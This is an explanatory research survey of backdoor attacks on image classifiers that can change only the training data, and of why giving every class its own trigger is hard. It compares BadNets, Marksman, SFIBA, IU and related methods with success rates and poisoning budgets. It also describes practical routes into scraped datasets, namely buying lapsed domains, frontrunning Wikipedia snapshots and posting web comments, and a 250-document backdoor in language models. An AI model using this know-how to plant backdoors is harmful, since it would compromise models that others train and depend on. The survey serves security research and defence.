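# Backdoor attacks that can change only the training data, and why they struggle to cover every class

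## Backdoors planted through training data, and what the attacker may touch

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine learning model learns in training and shows only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then gives an answer that an attacker chose, but it works normally on ordinary inputs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as digits, traffic signs or the faces of employees. The class that a trigger makes the model output is called that trigger's target class.

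Some attackers edit the parameters of a finished model or tamper with the software that trains it. Others only alter some of the examples the model learns from, which researchers call data poisoning. Data poisoning requires much less of the attacker, who may never see the model. It has worked well with a single target class since 2017. Giving every class of a large classifier its own reliable trigger is much harder, and researchers disagree about why.

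### How a model learns a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked first with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary neural network that reads them with 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. (Later accounts often misdescribe it as a white square.) They checked that this corner is dark in every original image, so that no digit would carry the trigger by accident. Then they copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, relabelled them, and trained the network on the originals and the copies together.

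The backdoor forms because training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Suppose the altered copies show a 7 with a bright pixel and carry the label 1. The digit's shape doesn't help the network fit that label, because thousands of similar shapes carry the label 7. Only the pixel distinguishes the copies, so the network lowers its loss by learning to react to it. Ordinary images never contain the pixel, so this barely affects the loss on them. When Gu and colleagues inspected the first layer of the trained network, they found filters that only detected the trigger.

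The experiment covered all 90 combinations of a source digit and a different target digit, with a separate network trained for each. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. The error on ordinary images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tests such a network on ordinary digits has no reason to suspect it. In a second experiment, on US traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the model classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The model also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a Post-it stuck to it.

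Three quantities describe the result of any such attack, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the usual definitions in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. Gu and colleagues reported success on MNIST at a poisoning rate of 10%, which is high by current standards. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered only 20 of the 50,000 training images (0.04%) in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Across three datasets and two kinds of trigger, at rates between 0.04% and 1%, they achieved an average ASR of 96.3% by spreading the altered images over the whole variety of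 the data. All of these attacks had one target class.

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, which adds a trigger to an example and changes its label to the target class. Anyone who looks through the training set can notice a 7 labelled as a 1, even if they miss the trigger pixel. A clean-label attack alters only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, for instance by adding the pixel to some of the 1s. These examples are much more likely to pass a human check, but the network learns less from the trigger because the shape of the digit already explains the label.

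*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports results for dirty-label and clean-label attacks on CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with captions, where the caption serves as the label. With one common image network, a dirty-label patch reached an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, while the clean-label version reached 95% at 0.07%. With a different network, the clean-label attack reached only 19% at the same 0.07%, while the dirty-label patch reached 99.8% at 0.1%.

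### Levels of access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists six capabilities an attacker might have. They include control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code, and the ability to query the finished model. The taxonomy uses the term "label limit" for the clean-label case, in which the attacker can't control the labels. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker has to alter training data to plant the backdoor and later alter an input to use it. An attacker who can poison the dataset but can't supply the model with inputs therefore can't use the backdoor.

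The attacker in this report can do those two things and little else. A training-set-only attacker can modify training examples, but someone else trains the victim model on the poisoned data, and the attacker has no access to its architecture, parameters or training process. Many papers call this setting "black-box", but in other branches of the field a black-box attacker can send queries to the model and study the answers. Here the attacker can't, because the victim model does not yet exist when the attacker has to choose the triggers.

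Attacks that change only the training data differ in what the attacker may use to design triggers. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) allows a surrogate model, which the attacker downloads or trains and then uses to estimate how a classifier will represent images. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no surrogate and builds its triggers by signal processing on small blocks of the image. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) goes beyond data-only access and assumes full access to the model.

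| Access | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can consult when designing triggers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training | Data, training procedure, parameters | The victim model itself | Doan and colleagues |
| Training data, with a surrogate | Training examples only | The data and a stand-in model | Schneider and colleagues |
| Training data, without a surrogate | Training examples only | The data alone | Yin and colleagues |

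BadNets does not fit any one row. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who outsources training to a dishonest contractor, and in some MNIST runs they changed the step size and batch size to make training converge, which an attacker limited to the training data could not do. But the backdoor enters through the data, and later researchers usually class the method as data poisoning. Researchers also disagree about whether an attack that uses a surrogate model counts as black-box. Yang and colleagues apply the term to an attacker who uses a public pretrained network only to choose which images to alter.

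### Three goals with similar names

Write $f$ for the trained model, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true class and $T$ for the operation that adds a trigger. The commonest goal is the all-to-one attack, in which the trigger sends every image to the same class $\hat{y}$:

$$f(T(x)) = \hat{y}$$

In an all-to-all attack there is still only one trigger, but the outcome depends on the true class of the image. The usual rule moves every class to the next one, with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ standing for the number of classes:

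$$f(T(x)) = (y + 1) \bmod |\mathcal{Y}|$$

Gu and colleagues also tried this on MNIST, and the network failed to give the label the attacker intended on only 0.56% of triggered images. As Doan and colleagues point out, the attack is more limited than its name implies. Every class is the target for some images, but the attacker can't choose the target for a given image. A triggered 3 is classified as a 4, and no trigger will get it classified as a 7.

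The every-class attack gives the attacker that choice. It has one trigger, or one way of making triggers, for each class. Let $B_t$ be the operation that adds the trigger for class $y_t$, and let $M$ be the number of classes. In the form that Yin and colleagues use, the attacker wants

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B_t(x)) = y_t \qquad \text{for every } t \in \{1, \dots, M\}$$

so that the model is right on ordinary images and any image can go to any class. Papers also call this a full-target, universal or arbitrary-target attack. On MNIST the contrast is easy to count. There are 90 ways to turn a digit into a different digit. An all-to-one backdoor gives the attacker nine of them and an all-to-all backdoor ten. An every-class backdoor has to provide all 90 in a single network, where Gu and colleagues had used 90 networks.

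The training problem changes accordingly. Let $C$ be the set of clean examples and $P_t$ the set of images that receive the trigger for class $y_t$. Yin and colleagues make the sets $P_t$ equally large. Write $\ell_\theta(x, y)$ for the loss on one image $x$ with label $y$ when the network has parameters $\theta$. Training then looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,\,y) \in C} \ell_\theta(x, y) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{M} \; \sum_{x \in P_t} \ell_\theta(B_t(x), y_t)$$ The first sum rewards ordinary accuracy and the second rewards the backdoor. It is the victim who carries out this minimisation, without knowing that the data contain two kinds of example. The attacker decides what the operations $B_t$ do and which images they apply to, and after that can only wait. An attacker with control of training can do more, for instance give the second sum extra weight or redesign the triggers while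 the network learns, as Doan and colleagues do.

The second sum also requires the network to tell $M$ triggers apart, often from very few examples of each. BadNets never needed this, because with one target class the network only has to notice that a trigger is present. Trigger specificity is the degree to which one class's trigger activates that class and no other, and Yin and colleagues regard it as the main difficulty for an attacker who can change only the training data.

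For an every-class attack, researchers usually report the ASR as a mean over classes. Schneider and colleagues define $\text{ASR}_y$ as the share of validation images that the attacker can push into class $y$, and then take

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \text{ASR}_y$$

This number has a floor above zero, because a model that ignores triggers completely still puts each image into exactly one class. If the test includes images of every class, the mean for such a model is $1/|\mathcal{Y}|$, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes and 10% with ten. The mean also doesn't show how evenly the attack succeeds across classes. A mean of 80% could come from 1,000 classes that each succeed four times in five, or from 800 classes that always succeed and 200 that never do.

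Schneider and colleagues give a reason an attacker might want to target every class. Large models are expensive to train, so people train a model once and reuse it for many purposes. An attacker who poisons a public dataset is therefore unlikely to know which of its thousands of classes will matter. Yin and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that controls access to a company's internal systems. An attacker plants a backdoor that makes the system identify anyone as Bob, an employee. If Bob leaves and the company deletes his data, the backdoor becomes useless, but an attacker with a trigger for every employee could switch to Alice.

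The Bob story seems to support an attack on only some classes, since triggers for ten employees would probably have been enough. The argument from reuse is better because it applies to an attacker who cannot narrow down the target classes in advance. It is especially strong for an attacker who can change only the training data, since that attacker gets no second attempt unless the victim trains again on data the attacker can reach.

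### The budget on ImageNet-1K

ImageNet-1K, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, or roughly 1,280 per class. An attacker who alters 2,000 of them has poisoned 0.16% of the data, or two images per class if they are spread evenly. Poisoning 1% of the data means altering 12,800 images, about 13 per class. Poisoning 120 images per class means altering 120,000 images, or 9.4% of the dataset.

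The last figure is close to what repeating a single-class attack for every class would require. According to Schneider and colleagues, dirty-label attacks on a single class typically alter hundreds of images, and doing that for each of 1,000 classes would mean poisoning more than 10% of ImageNet-1K. Attacks that need fewer images per class would lower that share, though it is hard to say how far. Yang and colleagues used 150 altered images for a patch trigger with one target on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. A thousand times that is 150,000 images, or 11.7% of ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10 they used 20 images, which would scale to 1.6% of ImageNet-1K. Both estimates are crude because they assume that an attack needs no more images on a larger dataset and that a thousand triggers do not interfere with each other.

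The percentage of poisoned data may also not be the right measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that contained a fixed number of poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. These models had to learn only one trigger and one bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show what would happen with 1,000 triggers. But if image classifiers behave in the same way, an attacker on ImageNet-1K should worry more about having only two examples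 per class than about the percentage, and a larger dataset with the same classes would not make the attack much harder.

### Whether outsiders can really alter training data

For years, papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get altered examples into someone's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Publishers of very large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses are on internet domains whose owners have let them lapse, and whoever buys such a domain decides what later users receive. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning and calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned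 pictures.

They also bought a few of the domains and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. A second method, frontrunning, works on Wikipedia, whose official snapshots copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. Moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot preserves it.

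These prices can be compared with the ImageNet-1K budgets only as proportions, since the study did not include ImageNet-1K. For $1,000 an attacker could have bought at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, 0.10% of COYO-700M or 0.12% of Conceptual 12M. A budget of 0.16% would therefore take a little more than $1,000, and it is well within the share of images on lapsed domains, which was between 0.7% and 1.5% in these three datasets. A budget of 9.4% is more than the lapsed share of any dataset that Carlini and colleagues examined, including an old set of celebrity faces where that share had reached 6.5%.

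The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions. This constraint is much looser than the clean-label one, because the buyer can choose domains by their captions and then replace the images entirely. For example, the buyer can pair a picture of a dog with a trigger with a caption about a cat. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and made the trained model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. Their attack used no trigger, so it is evidence about what an attacker can access, but little evidence about how well a backdoor would have worked.

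The 2023 prices are now out of date. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added integrity checks, which compare a fingerprint of each downloaded file with that of the original. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no such checks. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, and found no malicious case.

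A backdoor can also get into scraped data without an attacker. In CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, about 0.03% of the dataset, all with the same caption. They suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger, and they reconstructed a trigger pattern from their own CLIP model and another from a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset, Conceptual 12M. When pasted onto ordinary test images, the two patterns had success rates of 92% and 99%. Nobody had designed this trigger or tuned it to a model, which suggests that the right examples in the data are enough to create a backdoor.

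In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They used saved copies of pages to avoid harming anyone. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section, 72% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of 0.13%. At this rate, an attacker who wants to plant the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. Advertisements would not work, because their text does not appear in the scraped page.

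An outsider who gets in by such routes rarely gets a convenient set of examples from one class. Schneider and colleagues argue that in web-scale image datasets with thousands of classes, the images an attacker can reach are scattered, and probably no single class contains enough of them for a conventional attack on that class. An every-class attack that needed only one or two examples per class could use them all.

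## The view that covering every class requires control of training

Doan and colleagues argue that repeating a single-target attack for every class, with one patch for stop signs, another for speed-limit signs and so on, breaks down as the number of classes grows. The network has to recognise each extra trigger and distinguish it from the others, using the same parameters it needs for ordinary images. The triggers don't work if the attacker poisons only a few examples, but poisoning many makes the model noticeably worse at classifying ordinary images, which gives its owner a reason to investigate or discard it.

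Doan and colleagues' alternative, Marksman, uses a second network to design the triggers while the classifier is learning, so that each can adapt to the other. The attacker must therefore control the training process. If repeating triggers were the only other option, an attacker who can only edit data would be left with the method that fails. They don't draw that conclusion, and one of their experiments counts against it, but their comparisons are the best evidence for it.

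### How Marksman learns its triggers

The second network is a class-conditional generator. It takes an image $x$ and a target class $c$ and produces a pattern $g(c,x)$, which the attacker adds to the image:

$$T(c,x) = x + g(c,x), \qquad \|g(c,x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The bound means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Doan and colleagues set it to 0.05, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the altered images look the same as the originals. The generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a compact code and expands it again, and it receives the target class as a learned vector. A single generator serves all the classes and makes a different pattern for each image, so the attacker's secret is the generator itself. The attack requires a digital copy of the image before the classifier sees it, so a Post-it on a stop sign would not work as a trigger.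 Doan and colleagues leave physical attacks to future work.

Let $\theta$ stand for the classifier's parameters and $\xi$ for the generator's. As before, $C$ is the set of clean examples and $\ell_\theta$ the loss, and $P$ is now the set of examples that receive a trigger. Marksman's objective has two levels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in C} \ell_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{(x,y)\in P,\; c\neq y} \ell_\theta\big(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(c,x),\,c\big)$$

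$$\text{where}\quad \xi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\xi \sum_{(x,y)\in P,\; c\neq y} \ell_\theta\big(T_\xi(c,x),\,c\big) - \beta\,\|g(c,x)\|_2$$

The first line is close to the training problem for any attack that covers every class, with a weight $\alpha$ on the backdoor, but the triggers are no longer fixed. They come from the generator $\xi^*(\theta)$, which the second line defines as the one that works best against the current classifier. The term with $\beta$ rewards larger patterns within the bound, so that the trigger spreads over the whole image instead of shrinking to a few pixels.

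(The role of $\alpha$ in the formula doesn't match the experiments. Doan and colleagues found the best results near 0.8 and no backdoor at all when $\alpha = 1$. That only makes sense if $\alpha$ weighted the clean examples in their code and $1-\alpha$ the backdoor.)

Finding the best generator for every value of $\theta$ would be impractical, so Marksman alternates between training the classifier and training the generator. Each step trains the classifier on a small batch of clean images and a batch of triggered ones. It also trains a working copy of the generator, but this only occasionally replaces the copy that makes the triggers, for instance once per epoch (one pass through the training data). Doan and colleagues took the idea from reinforcement learning. When they changed the generator constantly, the classifier had to keep adjusting to new triggers, and training converged very slowly.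 With the slower schedule, it converged in fewer epochs.

An attacker who can change only the training data cannot update the trigger generator against the victim model. Each update requires calculating how a small change in the trigger would change the classifier's loss. That depends on the victim's $\theta$, which doesn't exist yet when the attacker supplies the data. The attacker also cannot vary the trigger on an image during training. Marksman draws new images and target classes at every step, so over 500 epochs the same photograph can appear with many different triggers, whereas each altered image in a poisoned dataset keeps one trigger and one label throughout.

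### The comparisons with repeated triggers

Doan and colleagues built three every-class attacks, each of which repeats one type of trigger with a variation for each class. PatchMT gives each class its own BadNets-style patch. ReFoolMT gives each class its own faint reflection, like one in a window. WaNetMT bends the image slightly, varying the fineness and strength of the bending by class.

They ran these and Marksman on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). For each test image, they tried every class except the true one as the target. The table gives the mean ASR in per cent, with the loss of benign accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

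| Dataset | Poisoning rate | PatchMT | ReFoolMT | WaNetMT | Marksman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 29.8 (1.4) | 34.1 (1.2) | 78.4 (2.0) | 100 (0.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 48.7 (0.7) | 73.0 (0.6) | 30.8 (4.6) | 100 (0.5) |
| GTSRB | 10% | 37.6 (3.1) | 80.2 (4.3) | 1.2 (4.1) | 99.7 (1.0) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 0.3 (0.2) | 13.7 (0.4) | 37.6 (1.7) | 99.9 (0.4) |
| MNIST | 50% | 99.6 (2.2) | 89.3 (4.7) | 90.9 (1.9) | 100 (0.1) |
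| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 99.0 (5.8) | 98.4 (3.0) | 99.9 (2.0) | 100 (0.7) |
| GTSRB | 50% | 99.3 (5.1) | 97.7 (8.5) | 99.9 (3.2) | 99.9 (0.1) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 95.1 (5.2) | 84.3 (15.0) | 99.9 (3.1) | 99.9 (0.2) |

The patches show the dilemma most clearly. At 10%, they leave accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet almost unchanged, but their ASR is 0.3%, about what a model would score if it ignored the triggers and made its usual mistakes. At 50%, they nearly always work, but the model's accuracy drops 5.2 points from only 58%. Marksman avoids this dilemma at both rates. It also covers the classes evenly. At 10% on MNIST, its ASR is 99.7% for its weakest digit, whereas ReFoolMT's is 95.4% for one digit and 0.6% for another.

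A shortage of examples can't fully explain PatchMT's failures. It altered 10% of CIFAR-10, which is 500 images per class if they were spread evenly, but the ASR was still only 48.7%. The single-target attacks of Yang and colleagues needed 20 images on the same dataset. Having ten patches in one model seems to have made each much harder to learn, as Doan and colleagues would expect.

Some details are weaker than the overall result. The text describes both PatchMT and ReFoolMT as below 50% at the lower rate, but ReFoolMT reached 73.0% and 80.2% on two of the datasets. The accuracy losses also aren't all measured from the same clean model. On GTSRB at 50%, adding the loss back to the reported accuracy gives 99.4% for the three repeated attacks and 98.7% for Marksman. Measured from the higher figure, Marksman would have lost 0.8 points, which is still much less than the other three attacks lost.

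Later reruns reproduce Marksman's success rate, but not always its small effect on clean accuracy. *Imperio* (Chow, Wei and Yu, 2024) used the released code and reported an ASR of 100% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a loss of 1.8 points. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported losses of 7.2 points with one network and 3.8 with another on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at 10% poisoning. Marksman's triggers are also fragile. In *Imperio*'s tests, saving the triggered images as fairly high-quality JPEG files cut Marksman's ASR on Tiny-ImageNet from 100% to 1.6%. *Imperio*'s own attack, which also trains the generator and classifier together, kept an ASR of 84.5%, so the weakness comes from Marksman's particular triggers and not from joint training as such.

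### What the comparisons leave open

The table shows that three kinds of repeated trigger did badly in these experiments. The claim that an attacker needs control of training follows only if these three represent everything a data-only attacker could do, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

One is that other repeated triggers do better. Among the attacks that Chow and colleagues reran is the Random Backdoor of Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which uses random patches in varying positions and needs nothing from the model. With 10% poisoning it reached 100% on CIFAR-10 and cost half a point of accuracy. PatchMT had managed less than half that success rate on the same dataset, so its failure there came from the choice of patches or the training settings, and not from repetition. On Tiny-ImageNet the dilemma returns. Random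 patches still reached 99.9%, but the model lost 9 points. Doan and colleagues therefore seem to be right about repetition with 200 classes and wrong about it with ten. (On ImageNet-1K, Schneider and colleagues found that with separately chosen triggers, poisoning some classes did nothing for the others.)

Control of training isn't enough to cover every class either. Salem and colleagues built c-BaN, a generator that takes the target label as an input, two years before Marksman, although Doan and colleagues present Marksman as the first attack to reach any class. When Chow and colleagues reran c-BaN with full control of training, it scored only 72.0% on Tiny-ImageNet and lowered accuracy by 8.9 points.

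The more basic problem is that Marksman differs from the other attacks in the table in two ways, either of which could explain the gap. It learns its triggers instead of picking them by hand or at random, and it trains the classifier alongside the trigger generator instead of on fixed triggers. Separating the two effects would require learning triggers on one model and then using them, unchanged, to poison the training data for another.

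Doan and colleagues ran this experiment. They trained a generator together with one classifier, froze the generator, used it to poison a dataset, and trained a second classifier from scratch on the poisoned data. The second classifier had the same architecture as the first in some runs and a different one in others. Over eight runs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the ASR was between 99.1% and 100%, with benign accuracy close to that of the original attack. They comment that Marksman can still be effective when the adversary can reach only the training data. On these datasets, then, the learned triggers were enough for the attack to succeed without any control of the victim's training.

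The experiment is small. It uses datasets with 10 and 43 classes but not the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, where the case for joint training is strongest. The paper also doesn't give the poisoning rate used in the experiment.

### Generators trained on one model and used on another

Chow and colleagues ran the missing test on Tiny-ImageNet. Their generator takes a written instruction, such as a class name, instead of the class number that Marksman's takes. A language model turns the instruction into a vector. They first trained the generator jointly with a ResNet-18, a common image network. To simulate an attacker who can change only the training data, they then froze the generator, used it to add triggers to some of the training images, changed those images' labels to match, and trained new models from scratch.

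| Poisoning rate | ASR, victim also a ResNet-18 | ASR, victim a VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 99.1% |

These figures are for instructions that the generator had seen in training. With full control of training, the same attack scored 99.8%, so losing that control lowered the score by about one point at the 10% rate. PatchMT had an ASR of 0.3% at the same nominal rate. Trigger design therefore seems to matter far more than control of training.

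Chow and colleagues describe this attacker as someone with access to only a few training samples, which understates the access required. Even the lowest poisoning rate means altering about 4,000 images, or 20 per class, and the generator was trained on the Tiny-ImageNet training set before it poisoned any images. An outsider would need that dataset or a very similar one. This is realistic for public benchmarks and scraped web images, but usually not for a company's private photographs. Salem and colleagues had reported a similar result on MNIST, an easier problem, where generators trained in advance reached 100% with about 10% of the data poisoned.

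In both experiments, the attacker still had to train a backdoored model. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that step by using a publicly available ResNet-18, already trained on clean ImageNet-1K, as the surrogate. A generator learns to produce one noise pattern for each of the 1,000 classes that makes the surrogate choose that class. It is penalized whenever the PSNR, a measure in decibels of how closely the altered image matches the original, falls below a threshold, normally 30. Because the surrogate never changes, no alternating updates are needed. Once the generator is trained, the attacker only poisons and relabels data.

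With two altered images per class, 0.16% of the dataset, the mean attack success rate on a ResNet-18 victim was 72.0%. With eight per class, or 0.62%, it was 93.8%. Benign accuracy was unchanged at about 69.7%. The abstract reports up to 91.3% at rates as low as 0.16%, but the main results don't include that figure, and it may belong to more visible triggers, which worked better. The attack covered five times as many classes as any of Marksman's experiments, at less than a tenth of the poisoning rate. This makes it hard to maintain that an every-class attack requires control of training, though the success rate with two images per class is well short of what Marksman achieves with that control.

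However, the attack may partly work without any backdoor, because a pattern that makes a clean surrogate choose the wrong class may do the same to a clean victim. Such patterns are called adversarial examples. Doan and colleagues suspected that their generator was learning something like them, which would explain why it worked so well on other models. Yin and colleagues tested this for *FFCBA*, a clean-label attack with a similar generator. On two models that had not been trained on poisoned data, the triggers succeeded 29.7% and 27.3% of the time, compared with more than 99% after poisoning.

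Lin and colleagues offer indirect evidence on the same point from a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from the surrogate's. With two poisoned images per class, the ASR on the transformer was only 5.1%, so the patterns alone can't have had much effect on it. With eight per class, the ASR rose to 75.4%, and nearly all of that increase must have come from what the transformer learned from the poisoned images.

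## The view that each class needs a separate place for its trigger

Lin and colleagues' attacker used a pretrained model to find a thousand triggers that a network can tell apart. An attacker who has only the data needs another way to keep the triggers distinct, and must choose it before there is a network to test it on. Yin and colleagues argue that backdoors for different classes interfere with one another during training if their triggers are too similar, and that an attacker can prevent this by giving each class its own small area of the image. SFIBA, the attack they built on this idea, reached every class of a 100-class dataset without a surrogate model. Earlier attacks had tried to separate the triggers by brightness, colour or position, but none had more than ten target classes in their original experiments.

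### Early attempts with a few target classes

*One-to-N & N-to-One* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2020) used a single patch in the bottom right corner of the image and varied how strongly it changed the pixels, with each strength standing for a different target class. This One-to-N attack is simple and needs to change only the training data, but its triggers have the same shape and position and differ only in strength.

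An experiment with an ordinary single-target backdoor suggests why that is a problem. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a small black and grey square as the trigger, then changed the shade of grey at test time. Darker greys made the ASR fall sharply, while lighter ones made no difference. A network that has learned one trigger strength seems to treat anything stronger as the same trigger, but One-to-N needs it to assign a slightly stronger patch to a different class.

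Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) could not get the code for One-to-N, so in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* they rebuilt it from its description and gave it four target classes. Its attack success rate was 99.6% on MNIST, 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on GTSRB. But the CIFAR-10 rate fell to 12.9% when they shrank the test images and padded them back to their original size.

Colour channels separate the triggers more cleanly. A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue, and the first layer of a typical network has separate weights for each channel. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) hid two bytes of text in one of the three channels, and the choice of channel determined the target class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the average ASR for each channel was between 93.0%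 and 95.1% on CIFAR-10, and between 91.6% and 93.3% on ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet. Benign accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point. The method can target at most three classes because an image has only three colour channels.

Hou and colleagues' own attack, M-to-N, uses greyscale copies of training images from the target classes as triggers, rather than giving each class a separate position or colour. The attacker trains three neural networks on the training data, without the victim model: one to hide a trigger across the whole of another image, one to recover the trigger, and one to distinguish altered images from real ones. $M$ is the number of interchangeable triggers per class and $N$ is the number of target classes, which never exceeded five in the experiments. With five target classes and one trigger each, the ASR was between 95.1% and 99.8% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

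M-to-N depends heavily on how much of the hidden picture remains in the altered image. In a CIFAR-10 test with four targets, the ASR fell from 99.4% to 11.1% when Hou and colleagues trained the hiding network without the network that recovers the picture. The altered images looked even more like the originals, with a PSNR of 49 decibels instead of 44, but the hiding network was no longer trained to keep the picture recoverable and presumably left too little of it for the victim model to learn from.

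Trigger position had already been used to target every class of a small dataset. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem et al.) divided the image into non-overlapping regions and assigned one to each class. Its Random Backdoor placed a patch of random pixels somewhere in the intended class's region. Because the pixels were random, only the position could identify the class, so no two classes could share a position. The ASR was close to 100% for every class on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces sorted into eight classes. However, the patches were plainly visible, and in these experiments the attacker generated new ones throughout training, which an attacker who can change only the training data cannot do.

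### How SFIBA separates its triggers

Yin and colleagues wanted triggers that cover every class, are hard to see and require no model. They relied on position because of another result from Li, Zhai and colleagues. Moving the black and grey square by only two or three pixels at test time reduced the ASR from 100% to below 50%, and mirroring the whole image reduced it to about 1%. If a backdoor depends so closely on one position, a similar mark elsewhere in the image should be able to serve as the trigger for another class.

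SFIBA divides the image into square blocks and assigns each class one block in one colour channel. The trigger for a class might change only the green values in a block near the top left corner. Up to three classes can share a block, one in each channel. Each altered image contains only one trigger.

Fixed blocks could fail when the victim uses data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting, rotating, flipping or cropping training images to add variety. A shift might push one class's trigger into another class's block. Yin and colleagues therefore leave space between the blocks by placing each in one corner of an otherwise empty square twice as wide. They also give triggers in adjacent blocks different shapes, so that one changes only horizontal detail and its neighbour only vertical detail.

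The triggers must also be hard to see, so SFIBA makes its changes in the frequency domain. A Fourier transform describes a block as a sum of wave patterns and separates the strength of each wave from the position of its crests. The crest positions carry most of what people recognise in a picture, so SFIBA alters only the strengths. Within these, it uses a wavelet transform, which sorts detail by direction and scale, to find components with little energy. Singular value fusion then makes the visible effect less sensitive to small changes in the trigger's strength. Finally, SFIBA converts the block back into pixels and adjusts the trigger's strength for each image, aiming for a PSNR between 40 and 42 decibels.

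A PSNR of 40 is far above the threshold of 30 that Lin and colleagues used, but the two numbers describe different kinds of change, because PSNR averages over the whole image and SFIBA alters one colour channel in a tiny part of it. On ImageNet100, a block covers 0.22% of the image. If the reported average of 40.25 decibels refers to whole images, as the published procedure indicates, the typical change inside the block is about 90 brightness levels out of 255, so SFIBA's trigger would be small but not faint on large images. The same calculation gives about 16 levels for the smaller images of CIFAR-10.

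### How many classes fit into an image

The number of available places follows from the layout. For an image $L$ pixels wide and blocks $l$ pixels wide, each block takes up a square of side $2l$, and there are three colour channels:

$$\text{places} = 3 \left\lfloor \frac{L}{2l} \right\rfloor^2$$

| Dataset | Classes | Image width | Block width | Blocks per channel | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
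| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 64 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | 256 | 12 | 100 | 300 |

(The paper's own formula for matching classes to places contains a slip. With ten classes it sends the last two to a fourth colour channel, which doesn't exist. Counting the blocks directly avoids the problem.)

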